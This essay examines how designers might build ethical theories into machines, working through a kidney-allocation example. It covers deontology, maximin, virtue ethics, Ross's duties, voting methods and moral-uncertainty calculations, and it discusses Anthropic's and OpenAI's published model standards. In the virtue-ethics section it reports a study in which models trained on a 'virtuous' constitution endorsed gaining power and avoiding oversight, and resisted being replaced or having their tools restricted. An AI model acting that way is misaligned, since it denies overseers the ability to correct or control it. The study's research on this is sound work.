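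Other versions of deontology also have problems. A contractualist machine that was certain of its principles could dismiss people's objections as unreasonable. Some philosophers deny that the death of many is worse than the death of one, and a few of them would decide whom to save by a lottery weighted by the size of each group. In a choice between human extinction and the loss of half the population, that lottery would give extinction a one-in-three chance.

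Absolute prohibitions are difficult to add to a theory. Every transplant carries some risk of death, so a program that must never risk killing a patient could not give the kidney to anyone. If the designer permits risks of up to 1 per cent, the program will accept a risk of 0.9 per cent and refuse one of 1.1 per cent, which seems arbitrary. When every option exceeds the limit, the prohibition gives the program no reason to choose the least dangerous one.

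These arguments are not equally strong. A related one, by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill, concludes that deontologists should do as little as possible, because almost anything people do changes who will later be born and so helps to cause whatever those people suffer. D'Alessandro himself thinks that another philosopher has answered it. D'Alessandro's scenarios also assume a machine that has great power and follows one theory whatever it requires, unlike a program that can only name a recipient for a kidney. He accepts that deontology may be useful in more limited systems, but he does establish that a theory can condemn harm and still fail to make a machine safe.

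He concludes that safety should come first when the possible harm is catastrophic, partly because extinction is irreversible and partly because nobody can be sure that a machine has the right morality. These are good reasons to restrict what a machine can do, but they don't support choosing one ethical theory over another, since people who disagree about ethics can accept the same restriction.

### Trust

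A machine that nobody trusts may do little good, so a designer could choose the theory that people are most willing to accept. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four studies with 2,604 participants on how people see human and artificial moral advisers. In the first, 1,008 British participants read about advisers' recommendations in dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. Each participant saw either only human advisers or only AI ones, including one who recommended the sacrifice and one who opposed it.

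Across the studies, people trusted artificial advisers less than human ones, and particularly distrusted advisers of either kind who gave utilitarian advice. They also expected AI to make utilitarian decisions. Even participants who agreed with an artificial adviser thought they were more likely to disagree with it in future than with a human adviser. Everett says in the University of Kent's *People's trust in AI systems to make moral decisions* that trust in moral AI "isn't just about accuracy or consistency".

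Utilitarian designers therefore have a practical problem, but the findings do not automatically favour Kantian ethics. Earlier research that Myers and Everett describe found that people trusted someone who respected others' wishes, even when that meant breaking a moral norm, more than someone who followed rules regardless of the harm. In another experiment, people no longer distrusted utilitarians who seemed predictable, although the evidence on predictability is mixed. A hospital that published its formula would be highly predictable. People might also react differently to the kidney program than to the advisers, since choosing between two patients does not involve killing anyone.

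Trust is also a weak reason to build in one ethical theory, because people can distrust good advice and trust bad advice. It matters mostly for its effects. If families refused to donate organs because they disliked the allocation program, patients would die, and a utilitarian would have to count those deaths. A utilitarian hospital could then have utilitarian reasons to install a program that follows another theory.

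### Fair agreement

A designer can also look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could fairly live under, rather than for the true theory. Iason Gabriel defended this aim in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) and considered three ways to find such principles. Designers could look for values that many traditions already support, each for its own reasons, as may be the case with human rights. They could ask what people would choose if they did not know their own position in society or moral beliefs. Or they could combine people's actual views through a procedure such as voting.

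Gabriel and Geoff Keeling (2025) develop the idea in *A matter of principle?* They think that two popular standards for AI systems, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", are incomplete. In their view, neither takes seriously the need to justify a system's conduct to everyone it affects. They propose that systems follow principles that emerge from fair processes, and expect these principles to vary with the setting.

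In the kidney case, a patient who rejects utilitarianism and doesn't get the kidney might still accept a points formula that patients, doctors and the public had worked out together before anyone knew whom it would favour. Telling her that utilitarianism is true would do little good. Such a process differs from training a machine on survey answers, because the participants can argue with one another and are choosing a rule to live under rather than judging a case.

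The obvious objection is that fairness is itself a moral idea, and people disagree about it. Someone has to decide whether patients on the waiting list should have more say than healthy taxpayers. A fair process can also produce an unfair rule, such as one that excludes prisoners from the list, unless certain rights limit what the participants may decide. The proposal therefore needs some moral assumptions, though far fewer than a complete theory contains. It resembles contractualism, but contractualists say what makes an act wrong, while Gabriel and Keeling ask which principles a developer may impose on people who disagree. If they are right, even a designer who had found the true theory would need a further justification for building it into a public service.

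### Leben's case for maximin

Leben offers one of the fullest defences of building in a single theory. He starts from biases in human judgement. People favour those who are familiar or related to them, ignore how their actions affect people far away, and have false beliefs about what is harmful. Designers cannot simply train a system on human behaviour, because they first have to decide which data are morally important.

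Leben argues that our moral intuitions come from a psychological system that adapted to enforce cooperation among self-interested organisms, and that moral theories try to clarify and generalise those intuitions. If the function of morality is to enforce cooperation, moral questions resemble engineering problems, and some solutions are objectively better than others regardless of culture. Machines might come to solve such problems better than people do.

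Finally, he claims that maximin solves the problem of cooperation best. A simple game with made-up payoffs illustrates why someone might think so. Two people who meet only once can each cooperate or exploit the other:

| | Person 1 gets | Person 2 gets | Total | Worst-off gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Only person 1 exploits | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Only person 2 exploits | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
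| Both exploit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Each person does better by exploiting, whatever the other does, so two selfish people end up with 1 each. Maximising the total favours an outcome in which one person exploits the other. Maximin favours cooperation, because the worst-off person then gets 3.

In the kidney case, maximin again favours B, because the worst-off person can then expect 5 years instead of 2. Leben says that maximin can produce a unique decision in even the most difficult dilemmas, but here it does so only after the designer has chosen what to compare. If the program compares the worst possible outcomes instead of the expected ones, the transplant counts as a failure whoever receives the kidney. A then has 5 years and B has 2 in both cases, so the options tie. Or suppose the hospital knew that A was 20 and B was 60, and compared whole lifetimes. With the kidney, A could expect 14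 more years and would die at 34, while B would die at 62 without it. If B got the kidney, A would die at 25. A is now the worst-off person either way, so maximin gives A the kidney.

Before he worked with Gabriel, Keeling objected in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) that maximin gives too much weight to the claims of the worst-off. Suppose the transplant in the kidney case would give A 40 more years but B only one more month. Maximin still requires giving the kidney to B, who would otherwise be the worst-off person, with 2 years to live. Adding more patients on A's side would make no difference. B's extra month would take priority even over 40 extra years for each of twenty people who already had slightly longer to live than B.

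A defender of maximin can say that someone who didn't know which patient she was would want protection against the worst position. The economist John Harsanyi replied in 1975 that this is unreasonable, because someone who always guarded against the worst outcome could never cross a street. Someone equally likely to be A or B in the altered case would surely prefer an even chance of 40 extra years to an even chance of a month. Rawls himself wrote in 1974 that maximin was a criterion for the basic institutions of society, not for small-scale questions such as how a doctor should treat patients.

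The earlier steps are also open to doubt. Calling it a bias to care less about distant people relies on the same contested intuition about distance as Singer's drowning child argument. And even if morality did evolve to support cooperation, it would not follow that cooperation is all that matters, since slave owners cooperated effectively with each other. A patient in a coma has nothing to offer in exchange for help. Leben could answer that people choosing principles without knowing their own position would protect such patients, in case they turned out to be one. But then the fairness of the imagined choice supports the principle, and the evolutionary function of morality adds little support. Leben invites readers who reject the link between ethics and cooperation to read his proposal as "cooperation for robots". On that reading, he has described one useful goal for a machine without showing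 that it is the right moral standard.

### What people bring to a theory

An ethical theory that works for people might not work for a machine. Stenseke (2023), in *The Use and Abuse of Normative Ethics for Moral Machines*, argues that ethical theories succeed in human life because people also draw on other moral resources. He thinks machines lack the resources that justify using a theory, and will for the foreseeable future. He concludes that designers should focus less on implementing theories and more on building systems that strengthen the human practices on which morality depends.

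D'Alessandro gives an example of what a machine might lack. If an ordinary person found that her favourite theory approved of risking human extinction, she would probably conclude that something was wrong with the theory. Common sense, uncertainty and social pressure would also hold her back from acting on it. A machine might accept the theory's conclusion and act on it. On a smaller scale, a doctor who applies a points formula, unlike a program that only adds up the points, may notice that patients from one clinic always come last and ask whether the formula is unfair.

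Stenseke's argument is strongest against programs of that sort. Language models have absorbed a good deal of human common sense, and researchers can test whether the models can use it to restrain a theory. People can also supply the missing judgement. If a committee reviews the program's decisions and can change the formula, the hospital is using the theory and the machine only does the arithmetic. That answers much of the objection for a transplant service, where a few people can examine each unusual case, but not for a chatbot that answers millions of questions a day.

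### Whether the choice of theory matters

The choice would matter less if the main theories agreed. Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that the best versions of Kantian ethics, rule consequentialism and Scanlon's contractualism support the same principles, and compared their defenders to people climbing one mountain from different sides. On his combined theory, an act is wrong when the principles that forbid it meet three conditions: things would go best if everyone accepted them, they are the only principles everyone could rationally will as universal laws, and nobody could reasonably reject them.

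Parfit had to revise the theories to reach this result, and many of their defenders do not accept his revisions. Contractualists often compare people's complaints one at a time, while consequentialists add them up, and the two methods can support different principles. Act utilitarianism is not part of the agreement, so a program like Jeremy, which adds up the pleasure from each act separately, would remain a rival. A designer who accepted the combined theory would still have to find out which principles meet its conditions.

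Other philosophers, including James Dreier and Douglas Portmore, have explored a more formal kind of agreement. They try to restate other theories as forms of consequentialism by ranking outcomes so that the acts a theory permits always have the highest-ranked outcomes. This works because an outcome can include the act that produced it. In the case of a surgeon who could kill a healthy visitor to save five patients, a program could score each option by the number of survivors and subtract 1,000 if the surgeon kills anyone. Sparing the visitor leaves one survivor and scores 1, while killing him leaves five and scores 5 − 1,000 = −995. The program therefore spares the visitor, even though it maximises a score as a utilitarian program does.

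The size and scope of the penalty determine which moral view the program follows. With a penalty of 1,000, the surgeon may kill the visitor if more than 1,001 patients would survive, which is a version of moderate deontology. A strict prohibition needs a penalty that no number of lives can outweigh. The penalty must also apply only to killings by this surgeon. If it applied to all killings equally, the surgeon would have to kill one person to stop two murders elsewhere, and most deontologists would object to that.

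Restating theories this way lets engineers run very different moralities on the same software. It also means that a system can maximise a score without being utilitarian in any interesting sense. But choosing the penalty raises the same dispute as choosing the theory, so the choice matters just as much.

### What two developers have done

The two leading developers that publish detailed standards for their models have not built in any single ethical theory. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) announced in January a long document that the company uses to train its Claude models. In that document, *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith say that by good values they mean genuine care and the practical wisdom to apply it, not "a fixed set of 'correct' values". This sounds closest to virtue ethics, but they do not commit the models to that or any other single theory.

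Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, partly because of how training works. A model trained to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this did not help the person, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the user. But the document includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on giving serious help to a biological weapons attack. These apply even if someone has convinced the model that ethics requires an exception. Askell and Carlsmith do not derive the prohibitions from Kant, but argue that firm rules make sense where mistakes would be very harmful, where judgement may be unreliable, or where people would otherwise try to manipulate the model.

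The document also ranks not undermining human oversight above being ethical, because training is imperfect and a model could have mistaken values without anyone noticing. D'Alessandro gives a similar reason for putting safety first. This priority is a sensible response to uncertainty, and a utilitarian and a Kantian could both accept it.

OpenAI has given more weight to legitimacy. Its *our approach to the model spec*, from March 2026, explains why its models should follow a chain of command and not pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. OpenAI argued that training models to obey only instructions that fit its own view of what is good for society would leave it "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is close to Gabriel's concern, although OpenAI still writes the rules at the top of the chain and doesn't need to have them approved through the kind of public process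 that he and Keeling recommend.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human intentions and values to exercise judgement in situations their instructions do not address. The guidance now rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering foreseeable consequences. Harm minimisation therefore combines elements of deontology and consequentialism.

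In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) nevertheless calls the five values deontological, in contrast to the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's document. The label fits the values' form, since they describe what a model should do more than what it should be like, but it fits their content less well. A strict deontologist would not trade duties against each other as freely as these values seem to require, and Mowshowitz himself remarks that the values frequently conflict. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

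That criticism matters for any hospital hoping to use such a model. Neither harm minimisation nor care settles whether A's extra year outweighs B's longer wait. Absolute prohibitions are also easier for a chatbot to follow than for an allocation program, because a chatbot can usually comply by declining a request, but if an allocation program chooses neither A nor B, the kidney is wasted.

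## Deciding without a single ruling theory

A designer who cannot justify choosing one theory can still build a machine that decides by moral standards. The machine could learn good judgement instead of a rule, balance several duties, avoid only what all the main theories forbid, or weigh the theories by how likely each one is to be correct. None of these designs depends on a single theory being right, but a machine that draws on several sources of guidance has more ways to make inconsistent judgements.

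### Virtue as trained judgement

Many defenders of virtue ethics think that nobody could write a formula for right action, a view philosophers call the uncodifiability of morality. Aristotle held that practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation calls for, deals with particular cases and comes from experience, which is why he thought young people lacked it. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however carefully someone wrote a moral code, following it mechanically would seem wrong in some cases.

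If McDowell is right, a points formula for kidneys will sometimes fail, but a machine might still learn what nobody can write down. Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, argue that virtue ethics suits machine learning because both rely on experience. In their example, a bus journey usually raises no moral question, but if an elderly woman gets on when every seat is taken, somebody should stand up. The hard part is noticing her, because the decision is then easy. When a kidney program receives a finished table, the program does not have to pick out the relevant facts, because somebody has already decided which ones to record.

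A trained program also consists of numbers that anyone could print out, so in one sense it would be a written code. The claim that morality cannot be codified is more plausible if it is about rules that people can state and follow. But if the program's judgements cannot be put into such rules, a patient who is denied the kidney may never get a reason that she can understand and dispute.

Berberich and Diepold suggest that a machine could acquire practical wisdom by imitating admirable people:

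1. Researchers record how these people act in many realistic situations.
2. A program infers from the recordings what they were trying to achieve.
3. The machine learns by trial and error, with rewards for achieving the same things.

Berberich and Diepold propose collecting new examples of exemplary lives from large numbers of people, because ancient accounts are too few and too remote from modern life. They concede that these people would not always act well, though they expect people to behave better when they know they are being recorded. Human inconsistency is therefore a problem again at the first step, when the examples are collected. The designer also needs a way to identify admirable people. If the right act is whatever a virtuous person would do, she cannot identify virtuous people by checking whether they act rightly, unless she has another standard of rightness. Berberich and Diepold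 suggest that each culture could choose its exemplars democratically, which would make the method human-centred.

Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simpler technique that starts from a template of virtuous behaviour. The program earns rewards for its task but pays a penalty for departing from the template. It maximises

E[R] − λL

where E[R] is the expected reward, L is the average squared difference between the program's probability of choosing each act and the template's, and λ sets how much the template matters. In a game modelled on *Papers, Please*, in which the player inspects travellers' documents, raising λ made the program choose the virtuous act more often.

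Ghasemi and Crowley want dispositions that last when incentives change, and recommend testing for this, but the formula's fixed penalty can't produce a disposition that holds however large the reward for breaking it. Suppose the program can either lie or tell the truth, the template tells the truth 90 per cent of the time, and λ is 5. If a lie earns 1 point more than the truth, the program does best by telling the truth 80 per cent of the time. If a lie earns 10 points more, it does best by always lying. Ghasemi and Crowley also ask whether reinforcement learning can avoid ultimately reducing all ethical guidance to a single score.

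Designers can describe virtue to a language model in words. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution (written principles for training a model) that draws on Aristotle and has numbered articles. The constitution is still consistent with uncodifiability. Under its first article, nothing may override "reasoned evaluation of what is fitting, truthful, and good in context", which requires the model to judge well but doesn't specify what a good judge would choose.

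Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, trained each model on one of three constitutions, which described a virtuous agent, a subordinate agent that accepts human authority over its goals, or a generic helpful and harmless assistant. When users asked for help with weapons, harassment or other harmful activities, the virtuous models were about as safe as the generic ones and safer than the subordinate ones. But they were more likely than either to endorse statements about gaining power or avoiding human oversight. In simulated workplaces, the virtuous models also resisted more than the subordinate ones when staff planned to replace them or restrict their tools.

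This result may reflect one reading of Aristotle more than virtue ethics in general, because the virtuous constitution emphasised autonomy and self-worth. Berberich and Diepold had predicted nearly the opposite, arguing that a machine with the virtues of temperance and friendship towards humans would not want to improve itself without limit. A designer who chooses virtue ethics therefore still has to choose and interpret the virtues. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that training a stable character can also produce stable vices, and that Aristotle explains how character forms but does not provide a machine's goals.

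It is also hard to check whether a model has learned a virtue or only its vocabulary. *MoralReason* (2025) trains models to reason in utilitarian, deontological and virtue-based ways. It rewards them partly for using certain keywords and acknowledges that this may miss moral nuance.

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) doubts that machines could have moral wisdom. He imagines a man called Adam whose father is in a coma. If the doctors stop treatment, the father's organs could save three people, and if they continue, he will probably live for another decade in worse health. Adam consults an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, follows it and sleeps soundly. Sparrow does not object to using an app to calculate mortgage payments, but he thinks Adam has treated a decision that was his to make as if anyone could have made it. He also thinks the force of moral advice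 depends partly on the adviser's own life. Sparrow's argument is persuasive about Adam but less so about a waiting list, because patients have good reason to want a decision that does not depend on who makes it.

In the kidney case, the virtues conflict much as the theories do. Fairness may favour B, who has waited longer, while benevolence may favour A, who is expected to gain more, or B, who has children. Two wise doctors could disagree without either showing a fault of character, and a program that learned from both would still need a way to choose.

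### Balancing several duties

In 1930, W. D. Ross listed seven basic duties: to keep promises, make amends for wrongs, show gratitude, distribute benefits justly, help others, improve oneself and avoid harming anyone. He called these duties prima facie, meaning that each one binds unless a more important duty overrides it in the particular case. If the hospital had promised the next kidney to B, for example, that promise would count in her favour, but it might not outweigh a much larger benefit to someone else.

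Ross's list of duties captures more of ordinary morality than a single principle does, but he gave no general formula for weighing them. *Kantian one day, Consequentialist the next* proposes a robot that draws on utilitarianism, Kant and Ross, and lets real or simulated moral emotions, such as guilt and compassion, decide when the three disagree. Emotions guide people's judgements, but they vary from day to day. Unless the designers fixed how the simulated emotions respond to each case, the robot could favour A in one emotional state and B in another.

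Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson instead have a program learn the balance from ethicists' verdicts. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, illustrate their system with a car that can take over from its driver. The ethicists score each act by how far it satisfies or violates each duty, and say which act is better. The program then subtracts the worse act's scores from the better one's. Two of the cases are:

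| Situation | Better act | Difference in staying in lane | Difference in respecting the driver's autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave the driver in control | 0 | +2 |
| The driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | Take control | +2 | −2 |

The program learns a principle from these cases as follows:

1. It starts with a principle that ranks every act at least as high as every other.
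2. The first case shows that this is too permissive, because the principle also ranks taking control at least as high as leaving the driver alone. The program therefore adds a condition: an act is preferable only if it scores no more than 1 point lower on autonomy.
3. The second case breaks the new principle, because the better act scores 2 points lower on autonomy. The program therefore adds an alternative. An act is now preferable if it scores at least 1 point higher on staying in lane, or if it scores no more than 1 point lower on either duty.

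The final principle gives the right answer in both cases. It also covers cases the ethicists never considered, and the program can trace each part of it back to the cases that required it.

This method can work with few examples. When Anderson and colleagues tested the approach in an earlier medical program, four training cases were enough to settle all 18 possible combinations of three duties. Using so few cases saves the ethicists time, but a mistake in one of the four verdicts could then spread to many other cases. In the Andersons' own test of GenEth, ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of 140 questions.

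GenEth also detects a contradiction when the ethicists call an act right in one case and wrong in another with identical scores. They must then find a morally relevant difference between the cases, either by adding a new feature or by scoring the existing ones more finely. This makes hidden reasons explicit, though an ethicist determined to save a bad verdict could probably invent a difference.

However, a subtler inconsistency can return when there are more than two options. Suppose the car could also nudge the steering:

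| | Staying in lane | Driver's autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Take control | 1 | −1 |
| Nudge the steering | 0 | 0 |
| Leave the driver alone | −1 | 1 |

The principle ranks taking control and nudging each at least as high as the other, so they tie. Nudging and leaving the driver alone also tie. Yet taking control ranks strictly above leaving the driver alone, so the ranking is not transitive. As with the hospital rule that ignored small gaps in survival, the cause is that two differences of 1 point add up to 2. Anderson and Anderson intend their principles to produce a transitive ordering, but their driving example has only two acts, so the problem does not appear there. Their longer principle, derived from four cases, has the same flaw. Further training cases could remove it, if someone thought to enter them.

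Anderson and Anderson also hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. This limit is sensible for a car or a care robot, which can often leave the decision to a person. But ethicists would probably disagree about A and B, so GenEth would return the kidney case to the hospital.

### What every major theory forbids

Designers could also start from what the theories have in common. In *Building Moral Robots* (2020), the philosopher John-Stewart Gordon proposes prohibiting certain immoral acts and solving other moral problems with a method that draws on several theories, to avoid biasing the machine towards one of them. The Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics' *What is a moral machine?* explains that the machine would have a binding list of prohibitions, drawn from what different theories agree people should not do. Beyond that, it would have some freedom in how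 it balanced the theories.

An advantage of requiring unanimous agreement is that the list can never forbid every option, as long as each theory permits at least one option in every case, because anything that one theory permits stays off the list. A list that needs only a majority can forbid every option. Suppose three patients need the same kidney, and each of three theories requires giving it to a different patient. For each patient, two of the three theories forbid giving that patient the kidney, so a majority list would forbid giving it to anyone.

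However, requiring unanimity makes the list short, because adding a theory can remove prohibitions but never create them. If act utilitarianism is among the theories, the list cannot include an absolute ban on killing a healthy visitor for his organs, because act utilitarianism would sometimes permit the killing. The designer can keep the ban by leaving act utilitarianism out, but then she has to justify that choice.

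In the kidney case, utilitarians and supporters of maximin agree that the hospital should not throw the kidney away. They disagree about A and B, so Gordon's list of prohibitions rules out neither option. The same will happen whenever two patients each have a serious claim, as they do in most of an allocation program's decisions. The prohibitions are therefore more useful for a household robot, which can usually find an act that nobody condemns. A hospital's decisions depend almost entirely on how the machine balances the theories after applying the prohibitions.

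### Weighing theories by credence

One way to balance theories is to treat the choice between them like a choice under risk. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) discuss Susan, who can give a drug to a human, give it to a chimpanzee, or split it between them. She thinks giving all of it to either one has an even chance of being right or deeply wrong, while splitting it would certainly be slightly wrong. They think she should split it because this avoids the risk of a serious wrong, even though it is not the best act under any theory she takes seriously.

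The best-known method is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. A theory's choiceworthiness score says how good or bad it considers an act, and a credence is a degree of confidence in the theory, from 0 to 1. The machine calculates

V(a) = Σₜ c(t) × t(a)

where c(t) is its credence in theory *t* and t(a) is the score that the theory gives to act *a*. It then chooses the act with the highest total.

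Suppose the hospital has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in maximin. Utilitarianism scores each option by the patients' total expected years, and maximin by the years of the worst-off patient.

| | Kidney to A | Kidney to B |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | 16 | 15 |
| Maximin score | 2 | 5 |
| Weighted total of these scores | 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 2 = 10.4 | 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 |
| Weighted total after rescaling | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |

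With the raw scores, B gets the kidney. In the last row, each theory's best option counts as 1 and its worst as 0, and A gets the kidney instead. Both calculations use the same facts, theories and credences, so the result changes only because the scale does.

Both calculations involve a moral assumption. Using the raw scores means treating an extra year in the total as being as important as an extra year for the worst-off patient. Since the options differ by three years under maximin and by only one under utilitarianism, A wins only if the credence in utilitarianism is above 0.75. Rescaling lowers that threshold to 0.5, but it ignores the size of the difference under each theory, so A's one-year advantage under utilitarianism counts as much as a forty-year advantage would.

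Tarsney (2017) argues in *Rationality and Moral Risk* that the content of the theories should determine how to compare them. A designer might apply this by looking for a case where both theories agree. For example, if only the worst-off patient stood to gain, both theories would count one extra year for her as an improvement of one year, which is a reason to use the raw scores. But for any other patient, utilitarianism gives an extra year its full value and maximin usually gives it none, so the designer would find no common unit there.

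#### When an unlikely theory takes over

Raw scores are most dangerous when one theory uses very large numbers. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that can reach only one of two rooms. One collapsed person is in the right-hand room, and there is an even chance that four people are still in the left-hand room. Utilitarianism favours the left, where the robot would save two people on average. A deontological theory favours the right, because the robot has a strict duty to a person it can see is in danger.

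| | Credence | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.99 | −1 | −2 |
| Deontology | 0.01 | −10,000 | −1,000 |
| Weighted total | | −100.99 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, although it is 99 per cent confident in a theory on which it should go left. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. A theory that hardly anyone accepts can control the decision if the stakes are enormous according to that theory. The same problem could arise in the kidney case, where a theory that gave a score of −1,000,000 to letting any parent die would dominate the other two even with a credence of 0.001.

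Szabo and colleagues prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is as vulnerable to fanaticism as a method can be. They propose two less vulnerable methods. One leaves out the most extreme scores before averaging. The other takes the median of the scores, weighted by each theory's credence, and they prove that it avoids fanaticism completely. With two theories, however, the median is always the score from whichever theory has more than half the credence. In the kidney case, this method would give the kidney to A, and maximin would have no influence, however much the worst-off patient stood to lose.

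### Treating theories as voters

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) built and tested two voting methods for programs that learn from rewards. They wanted each theory's influence to depend on its credence, not on the size of the numbers it assigns. They credit Kyle Bogosian (2017) with the first discussion of moral uncertainty in AI, but note that he provided no concrete algorithms or experiments.

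In "Nash voting", each theory has a representative within the program, and every representative has the same budget of votes to spend over a series of decisions. The representatives learn when to vote for or against an act, the program multiplies their votes by the theories' credences, and the act with the highest total wins. "Variance voting" leaves no room for tactics. It puts the theories' scores on a common scale and chooses the act with the highest value of

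Σᵢ Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(a) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

where Cᵢ is the credence in theory *i*, Qᵢ(a) is the theory's score for act *a* and its later effects, μᵢ is its average score for the available acts, and σᵢ measures how widely its scores typically vary.

Ecoffet and Lehman tested both methods on simple versions of the trolley problem. When the agent could only divert the trolley towards one person or let it hit several, Nash voting followed the theory with the higher credence, however many people were on the track. Each representative used all its votes because there was no later choice to save them for. When the agent faced two such choices in a row, the representatives learned to save some votes when little was at stake. Variance voting responded to the number of people in both versions.

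Another test added a compromise. With X people on the main track, the theories' scores were:

| | Push a man onto the track | Divert the trolley towards two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Neither utilitarians nor deontologists rank diverting the trolley first, but utilitarians consider it nearly the best option and deontologists consider it far better than pushing. Variance voting chose it when the credences in the two theories were similar. Nash voting almost never did, because the top option of the theory with the higher credence always won.

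Variance voting failed a different test. Ecoffet and Lehman added an option that would harm a huge number of people, which scored −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. The agent never chose this option, but its presence often changed the decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The very low score increased the spread of the utilitarian scores, so the difference between one death and several counted for less. Nash voting did not have this problem.

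The same thing can happen in the kidney case if the hospital rescales each theory from 0 to 1. Suppose someone adds the option of throwing the kidney away, which leaves A with 5 expected years and B with 2:

| | Kidney to A | Kidney to B | Throw it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | 16 | 15 | 7 |
| Rescaled | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Maximin score | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Rescaled | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | 0.6 | 0.93 | 0 |

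B now wins, although A won when the form listed only two options. The hospital could have thrown the kidney away all along, so the facts have not changed. The machine's framing effect comes from the method for combining the theories, not from human judgements.

No ordinary voting rule avoids every problem of this kind. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that a rule without an element of chance cannot meet three demands together: no single voter dictates every result, no option wins when every voter prefers another, and adding an option does not change which of the existing ones wins. Variance voting fails the third demand. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, without proof, that Nash voting meets the third but fails the second. They conclude that the best method depends on the setting. A hospital can reduce the harm by fixing the list of options in advance, but it would still have to defend its choice of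 options.

### Newer designs

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) avoids a common scale by ranking the theories instead of giving them credences. Its example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits two hours for a delivery, he has a 16 per cent chance of surviving. If he steals Carla's insulin, his chance rises to 75 per cent, but she has a 25 per cent chance of dying. If each death counts as −10, stealing has an expected value of −5 and waiting −8.4, so utilitarianism favours stealing, but a duty not to steal forbids it.

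For each possible outcome, their program checks whether, in hindsight, another plan would have avoided violating a theory, and whether the chosen plan was more likely to violate it. If both are true, there is reason for regret. The program picks the plan with the lowest probability of regret. The people responsible for the system can rank one theory above another or treat them as equals. This removes the need to convert duties into years of life, but a strict ranking creates the opposite problem to rescaling by credence. If the hospital ranked utilitarianism above maximin, a tiny advantage in total well-being could outweigh any loss to the worst-off.

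Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that a robot should lower its credence in utilitarianism when it lacks the time or computing power to predict consequences well. Because predictions can be reliable for one act and unreliable for another, the credences may differ between acts. This can lead the robot to reject an act that every theory prefers. Suppose utilitarianism scores two acts at 10 and 9, and deontology scores them at 2 and 1. Both theories prefer the first act. But if the credence in utilitarianism is 0.1 for the first act and 0.5 for the second, with the rest going to deontology, the totals are 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 and 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5, so the robot chooses the second act.

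Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses in the combined data, and they do not think it is necessarily a fault. But their proposal seems to confuse uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about morality. A poor forecast is a reason to consider a wider range of outcomes in the utilitarian calculation, but it does not make utilitarianism less likely to be true. The robot could therefore correct its forecast and keep the same credences for every act.

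Someone also has to supply the credences. *Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021) estimates them from people's choices, by sorting the population into a few groups with different moral preferences. This is more democratic than using the designer's own opinions, but a person whose answers are unstable could be put in different groups at different times. The share of people who hold a view is also different from the probability that it is true, so using these shares as credences is closer to holding a vote than to estimating which theory is correct.

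Finally, a designer can be uncertain about how to handle moral uncertainty. She could divide her credence between using raw scores and rescaling them, but she would then need a way to combine the two methods, and could be unsure about that too. MacAskill and colleagues reply that people cannot be uncertain at infinitely many levels, and sketch a rule for acting on the first level at which they are no longer uncertain. That may be enough for someone like Susan, trying to act reasonably given her own doubts. In a kidney program, however, the designer decides where to stop, and patients may not share her confidence at that level. The hospital should therefore publish the scores, the scale and the credences, since changing any of them could change who gets the kidney.
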